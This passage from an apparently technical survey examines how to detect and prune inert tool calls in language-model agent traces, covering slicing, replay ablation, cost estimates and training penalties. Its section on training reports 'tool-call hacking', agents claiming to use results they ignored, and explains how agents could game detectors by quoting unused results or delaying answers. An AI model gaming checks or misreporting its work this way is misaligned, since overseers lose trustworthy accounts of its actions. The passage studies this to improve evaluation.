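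Slicing drops the delivery date because its value never reappears. Slicing makes the opposite error, keeping an action that didn't matter, when values match by accident. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) lists common dates, status codes and short numbers as typical causes, and uses a language model to check each match. It also rejects matches on values the user had already supplied. For example, the result of call 1 might repeat the order number 4471, which the agent then uses to look up the delivery date. The number came from the user's question, so the match does not show that the second lookup depended on the first.

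An agent can avoid some of this guesswork by recording its dependencies as it runs. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) uses these records to trace the consequences of a false memory. It notes that missing links in the records can leave some consequences untraced, while false ones can make the agent discard sound work.

Deleting one call at a time flags both exchange-rate lookups because either one is enough without the other. The method can also flag a call that mattered if it checks the outcome too loosely. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) undoes each edit in an agent's finished code and reruns the task's tests. If the tests still pass, the edit looks unneeded, but the tests may never have run the affected code. A language model therefore writes extra calls to that code, which are run with and without the edit. The equivalent for an agent's trace would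 be to repeat the deletion on related requests, such as one about an order that arrived 45 days ago. Chance changes like those in Canale and Soulis's unaltered replays cause the opposite error, and could make even the loyalty lookup look influential.

Forcing an answer flags every action taken after the model has settled on one. In the refund trace, the model could work out 108 as soon as it had the first exchange rate, so this method would flag the second lookup and the calculator call. Unlike single deletion, it flags only the later of the two lookups. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) similarly defines redundancy in written reasoning as everything after the point where the model can already give the correct answer. It treats whether the model wrote a step "in vain" as a separate question, since a check written after that point might still have changed the answer if it had found an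 error. The method can also make the opposite error and miss a call whose output didn't matter, if merely making the call shifts the model's preference, as DeepEyes's irrelevant crops did.

Judge models can be wrong in both directions because they assess whether a step looks useful. Guo and colleagues had a judge classify what tools contributed in each run, and people audited 40% of its labels. The judge labeled a run "genuine contribution" if the tool supplied new, correct information and the agent used it. But when told not to use tools, DeepEyesV2 had already solved 59.7% of the problems in its runs with this label, and Thyme had solved 79.4%. The judge may have been right that the agent used the information, but the label does not show that the agent needed the call.

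### What share of the flags are wrong?

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce many wrong flags if most actions are influential. Suppose 20% of actions are inert, and a detector finds 80% of them and has a false-positive rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 actions, 200 are inert and the detector flags 160 of those. It also flags 80 of the 800 influential ones. One third of its 240 flags are therefore wrong. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inert actions, $s$ the detector's sensitivity (the share of inert actions it finds) and $\alpha$ its false-positive rate,

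$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\alpha}{\pi s + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}.$$

This hypothetical detector has an F1 of 73%, while the best average among the judges on RedundancyBench was below 30%. In the next table, its sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same and only the share of inert actions changes.

| Inert actions | Right flags per 1,000 actions | Wrong flags per 1,000 actions | Share of flags that are wrong |
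|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| 36% | 288 | 64 | 18% |
| 68% | 544 | 32 | 6% |

All four shares are plausible for some kind of agent. Most models in Soni's tests ignored a required result at most about 5% of the time. Li and colleagues classed 22% of steps in successful coding runs as ineffective, and Park and colleagues found that 36% of tool outputs went unused. In *CARE-PO*, a judge marked 68.0% of the calls in 221 traces from two models as removable. The last figure includes calls that the agent could have merged with a neighbouring one, as when it splits one search into two. Merging keeps the information from both calls, so not all of the removable calls were inert.

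These shares also came from detectors, so they are an uncertain starting point. If 5% of actions were inert, the detector in the table would flag 13.5% of all actions, and an analyst who trusted that count would think inert actions were almost three times as common as they are. To correct for this, the analyst needs the false-positive rate for the kind of trace being studied. A rate measured on repetitive web searches may not apply to an agent that looks up each private record once.

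### How many replays are enough?

Ablation has another source of false positives, because a deletion may change the answer only some of the time. Suppose an analyst deletes a call, replays the run 20 times and always gets the original answer. If each replay has a probability $p$ of giving a different answer, the chance of seeing no change in $n$ independent replays is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on $p$:

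$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Replays, all with the original answer | 95% upper bound on the rate of change |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the answer stays the same in all 20 replays with a call deleted, the deletion could still change the answer in up to about one run in seven, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of replays gives a quick estimate of this upper bound. If deleting a call changes the answer 10% of the time, the analyst has a 12% chance of seeing no change in 20 replays and flagging the call as inert.

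The calculation is simple because the answer never changed. If unaltered replays also give different answers, the analyst has to compare two rates, which takes more data. For example, if the answer changes in 10% of unaltered replays and 20% of replays without the call, the analyst needs about 200 replays of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

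More replays reduce only the errors due to chance. Deleting one exchange-rate lookup at a time will still flag both lookups, however many replays the analyst runs.

### Slicing and ablation on the same traces

No published study appears to have run both methods on the same traces and checked call by call where they disagree, although several have combined parts of this comparison.

*CausalFlow* combines recorded dependencies with its replacement test, but only on failed runs. Its formal model makes each step depend on all earlier steps, so a slice of that model would exclude no steps. Chen and colleagues had an agent follow the procedures they had extracted, which tested each slice as a whole but not the individual steps outside it.

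*EDGE* (2026) comes closer to testing the edges of a dependency graph. Its graph connects errors, such as a misread instruction that leads to a wrong calculation. The method rewrites a step to remove the earlier error, continues the run with the tool outputs held fixed, and has a judge check whether the later error is still there. If fixing the first error tends to remove the second, the edge has experimental support. The same procedure could test whether one tool result influenced a later call, although the graph covers only errors.

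*Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) compares two forms of ablation that score tools by deleting each one's contribution from recorded traces. The first runs the later tools again, so any tool that needed the missing output returns an error. The second deletes only the recorded line of output. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91, and both gave the same top four tools in all ten groups of tasks. This is encouraging for the second version, which takes less computation, but the scores rank tools over many requests, so they don't show whether the two versions agree about a particular call.

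A direct comparison would need an agent in a simulated environment that the analyst can restore to any earlier state. For each trace, the analyst would

- build one slice from copied values and another that adds control dependences labelled by a language model;
- delete each call in turn and replay the run many times, with the same number of unaltered replays as a control;
- delete calls together when they could have supplied the same information;
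- replace each result with several plausible alternatives, including ones on the other side of any limit, such as a delivery 45 days ago.

A call would count as influential if any of these changes made the answer change more often than it did in the unaltered replays. The slice's false-positive rate would be the share of influential calls that it left out. The analyst could also insert a few calls certain to be useless, such as a request for a weather report in a refund case, to check that both methods flag them.

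The refund trace suggests how much the methods might disagree. This table compares a slice of copied values with single deletions.

| | Deletion changes the answer | Unclear | Deletion probably changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the slice | 1 | – | 5, 6, 7 |
| Outside the slice | – | 3, 4 | 2, 8 |

The methods clearly agree on only three of the eight calls: the order lookup, the loyalty lookup and the email. The joint deletions and alternative results should settle whether calls 3 to 6 mattered, but whether the calculator call mattered would still depend on how "mattered" is defined.

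If slicing missed 10% of influential calls, the experiment would need about 380 influential calls to measure that rate to within three percentage points. It would need more if misses tended to cluster in the same traces, as they probably would when one missing edge cuts off a whole chain of calls.

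## Can flagged actions be removed safely?

If flagged steps are inert, an agent should do just as well without them. Engineers can test this without labelling individual steps, by removing all the flagged steps at once and comparing accuracy over many tasks. Several teams have done this, mostly to save money, and accuracy usually did not drop, though that can also happen when the flags are wrong.

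### Pruning written reasoning

Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in each chain of thought by True-Thinking Score, their measure of a step's effect on the answer. They then deleted some of the steps and asked the model to answer from the shortened chain. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH problems when they deleted the lowest-scoring half, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps.

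This contrast is evidence that the score measures something real, but the highest-scoring steps are an easy comparison. Later steps score higher on average and are more likely to state the answer outright, so deleting them would hurt the final answer even if the score were a poor guide to the other steps. Deleting steps at random would be a stricter comparison.

The team also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 chains with half the steps pruned. The table compares it with the untrained model and with one trained on chains shortened by a general text compressor.

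| Model | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | School maths accuracy | School maths tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| Trained on chains pruned by score | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |
| Trained on compressed chains | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |

The paper reports a 66% reduction in tokens on MATH, but the count fell from 732 to 488, which is a reduction of one third. On school maths the reduction was one fifth. Accuracy on school maths also rose by 11 points, which is odd because removing inert steps should not change accuracy. The training may have helped in some other way.

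### Trimming tool results

Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested random deletion on a coding agent in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*. In their system, AgentDiet, a cheap second model reads each long step two steps later and replaces useless, repeated or outdated text with a short note. In one case it cut a test log from 1,995 tokens to 259 by dropping the list of passed tests and keeping the one failure.

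AgentDiet reduced input tokens by 39.9% to 59.7% across two agent models and two sets of programming tasks. Total cost fell by 21.1% to 35.9%, including the cost of the additional model AgentDiet uses. The share of tasks solved changed by −1 to +2 percentage points.

While tuning the system on 100 other tasks, the team compared it with cruder ways of trimming. Cost is relative to the unmodified agent.

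| Treatment of long steps | Tasks solved | Average steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 65 | 39.7 | 1.00 |
| Trim with GPT-5 mini | 65 | 38.9 | 0.78 |
| Delete 75% of tokens at random | 64 | 45.0 | 0.79 |
| Delete everything | 58 | 45.4 | 0.66 |

When text was deleted at random, the agent solved one fewer task in 100. Some of the deleted text must have been useful, so stable accuracy doesn't show that deleted text was unneeded. The agent compensated by taking 13% more steps, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to recovering lost information. The removal test doesn't allow such recovery, but a live agent can repeat calls, so engineers who trim its context should track steps as well as accuracy.

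Park and colleagues saw the same recovery. Their cost reduction of "up to 35%" is the best case for five techniques combined. On average, the five techniques reduced cost by 23% and accuracy by 3% relative to the unmodified agents. Two of them, an index for searching files and an instruction to make several calls at once, remove nothing from the context. The other three remove text, and the team tested each of these alone with GPT-6 Luna on coding tasks.

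| Technique | What it removes | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Output compaction | repeated lines and formatting, before the model reads them | 5% |
| Context garbage collection | old lines that a small classifier predicts the agent won't reuse | 12% |
| Subtask stack | most of the record of a finished stretch of work | 6% |

The subtask stack deletes the most, about 91% of the tokens it processes, but saves only half as much as garbage collection, partly because the agent made 9% more tool calls to retrieve information the stack had dropped. With all five techniques on, between 17% and 29% of tasks cost more than before, depending on the model.

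### Skipping calls before they run

Trimming a call's result doesn't avoid the call itself. To do that, an engineer has to predict before a call runs that it will be useless. Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier, ToolGate, to make this prediction for their image agent. It reads the trace so far and the proposed call, then either allows the call or returns a message that the call was skipped. The table shows the effect on calls per question and on average accuracy over five benchmarks.

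| Agent model | Classifier's training data | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | runs on the same benchmarks | 2.73 → 1.02 | 70.8% → 72.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | runs on other questions | 2.73 → 1.00 | 70.8% → 71.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | runs on other questions | 1.34 → 0.20 | 75.2% → 75.3% |

Much of this came from blocking entire types of tools. A version of the classifier given only the agent's choice of tool reached 72.1% with 1.34 calls.

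The skipped calls may have changed individual answers even though average accuracy stayed stable. In the team's forced-answer test, calls had spoiled nearly as many answers as they corrected, so skipping both kinds could leave the average almost unchanged. The larger model's accuracy also fell by 1.4 and 1.2 points on two benchmarks of high-resolution pictures, where zooming in is most likely to help, but gains on other benchmarks offset these losses in its average.

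*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark built to separate necessary tool calls from unnecessary ones. It includes easy tasks that most models can solve unaided, such as small multiplications, and hard tasks that they almost never can, such as looking up an invented historical event. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state before the model starts writing, to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Depending on the prediction, the software starts the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it needs a tool or that it can solve the task directly.

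On average across six models, the probe reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Telling the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The next table splits both results by difficulty.

| Tasks | Calls saved per task, prompt | Accuracy change, prompt | Calls saved per task, probe | Accuracy change, probe |
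|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.55 | −6.3 | 0.66 | −1.1 |
| Medium | 0.47 | −7.9 | 0.54 | −3.4 |
| Hard | 0.35 | −11.1 | 0.24 | −0.8 |

The probe did best when it was clear whether a task needed a tool. It lost the most accuracy on medium tasks, which models sometimes solve without one, and these are probably the hardest cases for any detector. An overall average would not show where the losses fall, but Sun and colleagues report each level separately.

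### What a stable average can hide

A change in accuracy is the share of tasks gained minus the share lost, so it can be zero even when both shares are large. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had models describe people, places and other entities with and without a web search. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching and 0.86 when it always searched, but it would have scored 0.94 with the better of the two answers for each entity. The 0.94 overstates what a perfect detector could achieve, because GPT-5.5's answers varied at random and choosing the better one also selects for luck. Even so, searching probably improved some answers and made others worse.

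In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to write new test files while fixing software bugs, which it rarely did otherwise. It solved 359 of 500 tasks both with and without this request, but with the request it solved 27 tasks it had otherwise failed and failed 27 it had otherwise solved. These 54 tasks are 11% of the total, and *ReFold* found that two identical runs can differ by that much. The team ran each version only once, so the tests may not have caused the changes.

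Chen and colleagues also told two models that usually write tests not to write any. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49.0% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner used 32.9% fewer and solved 9 fewer. Neither loss is statistically significant, but the confidence intervals include drops of up to 6.4 and 5.8 percentage points. The team rightly declines to conclude that the agents work equally well without tests.

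A check that usually confirms the answer looks inert in nearly every trace, but it is useful in the few runs where it finds an error. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports this pattern in written reasoning. The reflections that models write after first reaching an answer usually reaffirm it, and mostly fewer than 2% turn a wrong answer into a right one. Those reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4% to 3.5%. A detector could correctly flag almost every one of them, and an engineer who then stopped the model from reflecting would still lose that accuracy.

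Whether a check is worth its price depends on the cost of the errors it catches. If it catches an error with probability $p$, the error would cost $L$ and the check costs $c$, the check is worth keeping when

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose a validation call costs the shop one cent and, in one refund out of 500, catches a mistake that would have cost 50 euros on average. It saves an average of 10 cents per refund, although it changes nothing in the other 499 traces.

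Ordinary benchmarks are too small to detect such rare benefits. Suppose a check rescues one task in 200, and 10% of tasks change outcome between runs by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% significance level, an engineer who runs the same tasks with and without the check needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.10}{0.005^2} \approx 31{,}000$$

tasks. The experiments above used between 100 and a few thousand.

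Removing the delivery date lookup in call 4 of the refund trace carries a similar risk. If 2% of returns arrive after the 30-day limit, an agent that skips the lookup and assumes a full refund is still right 98% of the time, but it overpays every customer who returns a parcel late. A test on 100 orders has a 13% chance of containing no late returns. An engineer could find the problem by deliberately testing a handful of late returns.

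Overdetermined steps are a separate danger. If an engineer removes both exchange-rate lookups because each was flagged, the agent has no rate. Deleting all flagged steps together from the refund trace would expose this mistake, unlike deleting each one separately. But a live agent would probably look up the rate again, so the answer would stay at 108 and only the extra call would reveal the problem. It is safer to remove flagged steps one at a time and retest the rest after each removal, as in observation-based slicing. This keeps one lookup but loses the comparison between two sources, which might have caught a wrong rate in the future.

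### Calls that change the world

Accuracy also doesn't measure what a call did outside the trace. For call 8, which emailed the customer, the consequences depend on what the engineer removes.

| What the engineer removes | Was the email sent? | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The result, after the call has run | yes | the word "ok" in the agent's context |
| The call, before it runs | no | the customer's confirmation |
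| The entry in the log that a reviewer reads | yes | the reviewer's evidence of the email |

AgentDiet does the first of these, so it can't undo or prevent an action. ToolGate does the second, but all six of its tools only read or process images. The tools in When2Tool only calculate or look things up, so neither paper's results are evidence that a classifier can safely skip emails, payments or file changes. If the shop's rules require a confirmation, skipping call 8 would break them without lowering the measured accuracy. An engineer should exclude such calls from automatic skipping or measure their effects separately.

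Reviewers may want to see flagged actions that changed something outside the trace first, in case the agent overstepped by doing something that contributed nothing to the answer. A log viewer could put these actions at the top and collapse only flagged calls that read harmless data, which would still make the log shorter and easier to read.

Some flagged calls that only read data also deserve a reviewer's attention. In call 2, the agent opened a customer's record that it did not need, which could be a privacy problem. If the order lookup had returned a fraud warning and the agent had ignored it, deleting the warning would not change the answer, so a detector could flag it as inert. But the reviewer would need to know that the agent had received the warning and carried on. Trimming should therefore apply only to the copy of the trace that the model reads, with the full log kept elsewhere.

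### Training against flagged steps

Developers can also train an agent to avoid steps that a detector would flag. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, trained an image agent with a penalty for repeated calls. For each training question, a teacher model listed the pieces of evidence that the agent needed. A judge model then decided which piece each call was aimed at. If $n_j$ calls were aimed at piece $j$, the number of repeats is

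$$D = \sum_j \max(0,\; n_j - 1),$$

and each repeat lowers the reward. The resulting agent averaged 70.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for the best similar agent, so the penalty did no visible harm to average accuracy.

In the refund trace, both exchange-rate lookups target the same evidence, so call 6 would count as a repeat and lower the reward, even if the agent meant it as a check. Long and colleagues' penalty would also count a retry after a failed call as a repeat. An agent trained this way may learn to trust the first result it gets. This is inferred from the formula, since they did not test how the agent handles a wrong first result.

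The same reward gives credit when the model's next piece of reasoning states the required information. This could teach an agent to quote results even when it doesn't use them. Training against a slicer that matches values would create the same incentive. An agent could avoid a flag on the loyalty lookup by writing, "The customer is a gold member, and the refund is 108 euros." The lookup would have no more influence than before, but the slicer would now link it to the answer. Training against forced answers could instead teach a model to delay committing to an answer so that its later steps appear to matter.

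No experiment described here shows an agent learning these tricks from a penalty on inert steps, but Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) report evidence of something similar in *Proof-of-Use*. They studied search agents trained with rewards for correct answers and properly formatted calls, and they describe "tool-call hacking", in which an agent makes calls but its reasoning does not depend on the results. In their example, they replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content", and the agent wrote that it had found the information and went on. They say they saw this consistently but give no rate.

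Their remedy is to add a substitution test to training. The agent must say whether each result was helpful and cite the passages it used. The software sometimes replaces the cited passages with unrelated text, and rewards the agent if it then becomes less likely to call the result helpful. This test is harder to pass by quoting alone. However, it measures whether the agent's judgment of the result depends on the evidence, and not whether the answer does. Ma and colleagues add a separate reward for answers that the cited evidence supports, but an answer can agree with evidence that the agent didn't need.

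A developer who trains an agent against one detector could reserve a different one to check the trained agent. If value matching finds fewer inert calls after training but replays with altered call results find as many as before, the agent has probably learned to quote results without using them.

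## What does each method cost on a long trace, and are there cheaper estimates?

Replays are more reliable than value matching, but they take far more computation. An analyst can slice a trace by reading it once, while testing every step by replay requires rerunning most of the agent's work several times for each step to account for chance.

### From steps to dollars

Suppose a trace has $n$ steps and the analyst replays each deletion $k$ times. After deleting step $i$, the agent has to redo the $n-i$ steps that followed it. The total number of repeated steps is

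$$k\sum_{i=1}^{n}(n-i) = \frac{k\,n(n-1)}{2} \approx \frac{kn^2}{2}.$$

Park and colleagues report that the coding sessions in TraceLab averaged 84 steps and 99,000 tokens. For a trace of that length, deleting each step in turn and replaying the later steps 20 times means rerunning 69,720 steps.

To turn this into money, the analyst needs the price of a model call. Park and colleagues give it as

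$$C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O,$$

where $R$ is the number of tokens the model reads from the cache, $W$ the number of new input tokens it writes to the cache, $U$ the new input it doesn't cache, $O$ the output, and each $p$ the matching price per token. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- The whole session leads to one answer. Real sessions usually contain several requests.
- Every replay has as many steps as the original run.
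- The context starts empty and each step adds the same amount, $c = 99{,}000/84 \approx 1{,}180$ tokens.
- The model writes 0.33 output tokens for every new input token, as GPT-6 Luna did in Park and colleagues' coding runs.
- The provider caches all input and still holds the unaltered part of the trace when a replay begins.

The repeated steps then add $kcn(n-1)/2$ tokens of new input, or about 82 million. Cache reads grow faster, because later steps read a longer context and also have to run again for more of the deletions. They come to

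$$kc\sum_{m=1}^{n-1} m^2 \approx \frac{kcn^3}{3},$$

or about 4.6 billion tokens. The table uses the prices Park and colleagues paid through Amazon's cloud service, which include a 10% surcharge.

| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol or Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | $50 | $503 | $1,006 |
| New input | $11 | $226 | $452 |
| Output | $15 | $295 | $590 |
| Total | $76 | $1,024 | $2,048 |

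On the same assumptions, the original run with Sonnet 5.5 cost $1.08, so the test costs about 950 times as much. Adding an equal number of unaltered replays as a control would double the cost of the test. Without the control, testing a trace twice as long would cost about six times as much, or $6,200. Replaying an Opus trace with Luna isn't a valid way to save money, because a weaker model may depend on steps that the stronger one didn't need.

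The total cost depends more on the assumption about the cache than on the assumption that the context starts empty. If the cache had expired before every replay, writing the earlier part of the trace to the cache again would add about $220. Starting with the 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions that Claude Code sends would change the total by only about 3%.

Most single requests take far fewer repeated steps to test than a whole session, because the median request in TraceLab led to only two tool calls. But testing one of the rare requests with 113 calls would take more than 126,000 repeated steps.

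Slicing takes little compute at any of these lengths. Value matching on 84 steps compares at most 3,486 pairs, and the backward search follows each edge once, so an ordinary computer can do both without calling a model. If Luna labels the dependencies turn by turn and writes 50 tokens for each, the labels cost about six cents.

The cost of forced answers falls in between. Forcing one answer per deletion, and leaving the later steps as recorded, takes only 84 model calls. But a provider's cache can't be reused past the point of an edit, so the model has to process everything after the deleted step as new input.

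| Method, for 84 steps at Sonnet 5.5 prices | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Value matching | 0 | almost nothing |
| Dependency labels from Luna | 84 | $0.06 |
| One forced answer per deletion | 84 | $9.50 |
| 20 replays per deletion | 69,720 | $1,024 |
| The same, with unaltered replays | 139,440 | $2,048 |

### Time, state and actions that can't be repeated

Replays also take time. In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested which tools an agent needs by removing some and running the agent in a simulated environment. Their 512 runs would have taken about 3.6 hours one after another, or 25 seconds each, on tasks that averaged 6.8 steps. At that speed per step, 69,720 steps would take about three days. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but a coding agent that runs a slow test suite at each attempt would need much longer.

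Before each replay, the analyst must restore the environment to its state at the altered step. They can save a snapshot after every step of the original run, or start from the beginning and repeat the recorded tool calls up to that step. Repeating the calls requires no model but roughly doubles the total number of tool calls. Neither method works for a trace found in a log months later unless the original environment still exists.

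Luo and colleagues used benchmarks whose state they could reset before every run. They warn that simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real ones, so a tool may look less necessary in simulation than it is in practice.

Testing the first seven calls of the refund trace on live systems, with 20 replays per deleted call, could send the customer 140 more confirmation emails. The exchange-rate services would return today's rate instead of the old one. If the analyst ran the test three weeks later, the delivery lookup would return 33 days, and the agent would answer 54 euros even with no calls deleted.

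The analyst can avoid these problems by intercepting the calls and returning the recorded results, as long as the agent only repeats calls it made before. If the agent makes a new call after a deletion, perhaps to a third exchange-rate service, the log has no result for it. The analyst then has to invent one, simulate the tool or abandon the replay.

### Deleting steps in groups

Deleting several steps at once may reduce the number of tests needed. Delta debugging does this for programs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) credits the standard algorithm, `ddmin`, to Zeller and Hildebrandt and uses it to shorten the examples in a prompt. The algorithm starts with an input that passes a test and keeps simplifying it as long as it still passes. *SkillReducer* (2026) applies `ddmin` to the descriptions that tell an agent when to use a skill, and describes the search as splitting the material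 into halves and discarding whatever isn't needed to pass the test.

A simplified version for the refund trace tests whether the agent still answers 108 when it can't make the deleted calls. We assume that the agent can multiply unaided, that it won't give a figure without the policy and the delivery date, and that its answers don't vary by chance. If the agent still answers 108 after a deletion, that deletion stays in place for later tests.

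| Test | Calls deleted | Still 108? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–8 | no |
| 2 | 1–4 | no |
| 3 | 7, 8 | yes |
| 4 | 5, 6 | no |
| 5 | 3, 4 | no |
| 6 | 1, 2 | no |
| 7 | 6 | yes |
| 8 | 5 | no |
| 9 | 4 | no |
| 10 | 3 | no |
| 11 | 2 | yes |
| 12 | 1 | no |

The search kept calls 1, 3, 4 and 5. It took 12 tests, four more than deleting each call separately would have, because half the calls were necessary and most group deletions failed.

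Groups pay off when few steps matter. If $m$ necessary steps are spread evenly over a trace of $n$ steps, and both numbers are powers of two, halving takes at most

$$2\left[(m-1) + m\log_2\frac{n}{m}\right]$$

tests. For 64 steps, that is 12 tests if one step is necessary, 38 if four are, 62 if eight are and 94 if sixteen are. Testing each step separately always takes 64. So with evenly spread steps, the method saves almost nothing once an eighth of the trace is necessary, though it does better when the necessary steps lie close together.

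When the answer is overdetermined, the order of deletion decides which duplicate survives, as in observation-based slicing. The search kept call 5 only because it tried deleting call 6 first, so an analyst who labels every dropped call inert will wrongly flag call 6.

Deleting calls 5 and 6 together changed the answer, while deleting call 6 alone did not, which is the pattern that redundancy produces. An analyst who keeps the results of every test, including the failed ones, can spot it. But the two lookups were next to each other. If they had been at steps 10 and 70 of a long trace, no group would have contained just those two.

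As *SkillReducer* notes, the algorithm also assumes that the test is monotone, meaning that adding material never makes a passing set fail. Agent traces can violate this assumption. Suppose one search returns a false claim and a later one refutes it. Deleting both leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting only the refutation may change it. If so, and the algorithm tries deleting the refutation first, it will keep the refutation, then delete the false claim, and will need another pass to remove the refutation, which is no longer necessary.

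Repeated passes lead to a one-minimal set, meaning that no single remaining item can be removed. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) compared one pass with repeated passes on the edits that coding agents made while fixing bugs. The number of tests grows linearly with the number of edits for a single pass, but can grow quadratically for repeated passes. In practice, one pass gave the same final code in 96.4% of cases and needed about 8% fewer test runs.

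They also choose better groups of edits than arbitrary halves. Their method first tries to delete all the edits an agent made between two test runs, then all its remaining edits to one file, then single edits. In one case, an agent changed 21 lines over three rounds while fixing a memory leak in the Linux kernel, but only three of those lines were necessary. The method discarded all of the first two rounds before testing individual edits in the third. It needed roughly half as many test runs as delta debugging on the finished code, and removed 17.9% to 32.9% of changed lines, depending on the agent.

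Each of those tests ran the edited program without rerunning the agent. The method also ignores file reads and searches because they don't change the code. It therefore finds edits that the program doesn't need, but can't tell whether the agent needed to read a particular file. The idea of natural groups should still apply to replays. An analyst could first delete a whole abandoned line of enquiry, and examine its separate calls only if the answer changes.

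### Replaying only the doubtful steps

Slicing can reduce the number of candidates before any replay. In Park and colleagues' benchmark runs, 36% of tool outputs were unused. If value matching flags the same share of an 84-step trace, the analyst has 30 steps to test. If those steps are spread evenly through the trace, testing them one by one costs about $366, compared with $1,024 for all 84.

The analyst can do better by first deleting all 30 together. Twenty replays of that deletion cost at most about $22. If the answer stays the same, and the agent can't repeat the deleted calls, the analyst can treat the whole group as inert, including any duplicates within it. If the answer changes, the analyst splits the group. Group deletion suits this list better than the full trace because most steps on the list should be inert. But removing 30 results at once may leave so many gaps that the agent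 starts over, so a changed answer doesn't prove that any one step mattered.

Another version tests only the steps on which two methods that take little compute disagree. In the refund trace, value matching drops the policy and the delivery date, while a labelling model would probably connect both to the calculation. Replaying those two calls 20 times takes 180 repeated steps, compared with 560 for all eight calls. The analyst should replace their results as well as delete them, because the agent might assume a full refund when the policy is missing.

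Luo and colleagues provide some evidence on how much slicing alone would miss. They removed tools from agents and compared the results with several predictions of whether the agent needed each tool. One prediction, based on static analysis of which tools can pass data to which others, had a precision of 89.1%, so most tools it marked as necessary were in fact needed. Its recall was only 67.5%, so it missed about a third of the necessary cases. They explain that agents often connect tools through reasoning in ordinary language, without an explicit link between the calls. These figures are for whole tools, not single calls, but they support using replays to check the calls that the slice leaves out.

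Stopping early saves replays too. If unaltered replays always give the same answer, one changed answer is enough to show that a step mattered. For a deletion that changes the answer with probability $p$, the expected number of replays, up to a limit of 20, is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{20}}{p}.$$

The expected number of replays is 2 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 9 when $p$ is 0.1. An inert step still takes all 20 replays, so early stopping saves most on influential steps and less on a list that slicing has already filtered. If the answer also varies across unaltered replays, a single change is weak evidence that the step matters. The analyst then needs a stopping rule designed for repeated looks at the data, because checking an ordinary significance test after every replay produces too many false alarms.

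### Regression on random deletions

Some methods estimate every step's effect from a few shared tests. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for the sentences in a model's context. They delete a random half of the sentences, on average, and measure the probability $f(v)$ that the model would still write its original response. Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not. After several such deletions, they fit the equation

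$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i} w_i v_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the estimated effect of sentence $i$. The left side is the log-odds of the response. Log-odds suit a linear equation better than a probability because they have no upper or lower limit.

In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't find 98 weights from 32 measurements, so the method uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this works because a response often depends on only a few parts of the context. On question answering and news summaries with two small models, 32 deletions generally identified influential sentences at least as well as deleting each sentence separately.

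Random deletion also helps with duplicates. Suppose the probability of answering 108 is 0.95 when at least one of two exchange-rate lookups remains and 0.05 when neither does. Random deletion removes both lookups in a quarter of the tests, and a regression without the LASSO penalty would give each lookup a weight of about 2.9, half of the joint effect on the log-odds. But each additional copy halves the weight. With five copies, only about one test in 32 removes all five, and each copy gets a sixteenth of the joint effect, a weight LASSO could easily set to zero.

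Long chains of necessary steps cause the opposite problem. If the answer needs four separate results, a random half of the trace contains all four in only one test in 16. If it needs ten, nearly every test destroys the answer, which leaves almost no variation in outcomes for the regression to use. An analyst could delete a tenth of the steps at a time instead of half, but would then need more tests to catch duplicates.

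For the 84-step trace, 32 tests at Sonnet 5.5's input price would cost about $3.50. These tests measure only the direct effect, because the recorded response and the remaining steps stay fixed. The method also requires the probability that the model assigns to a given text, so it won't work with a provider that returns only finished text. It doesn't need the model's weights, the numbers learned in training.

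### Learning the effects from earlier runs

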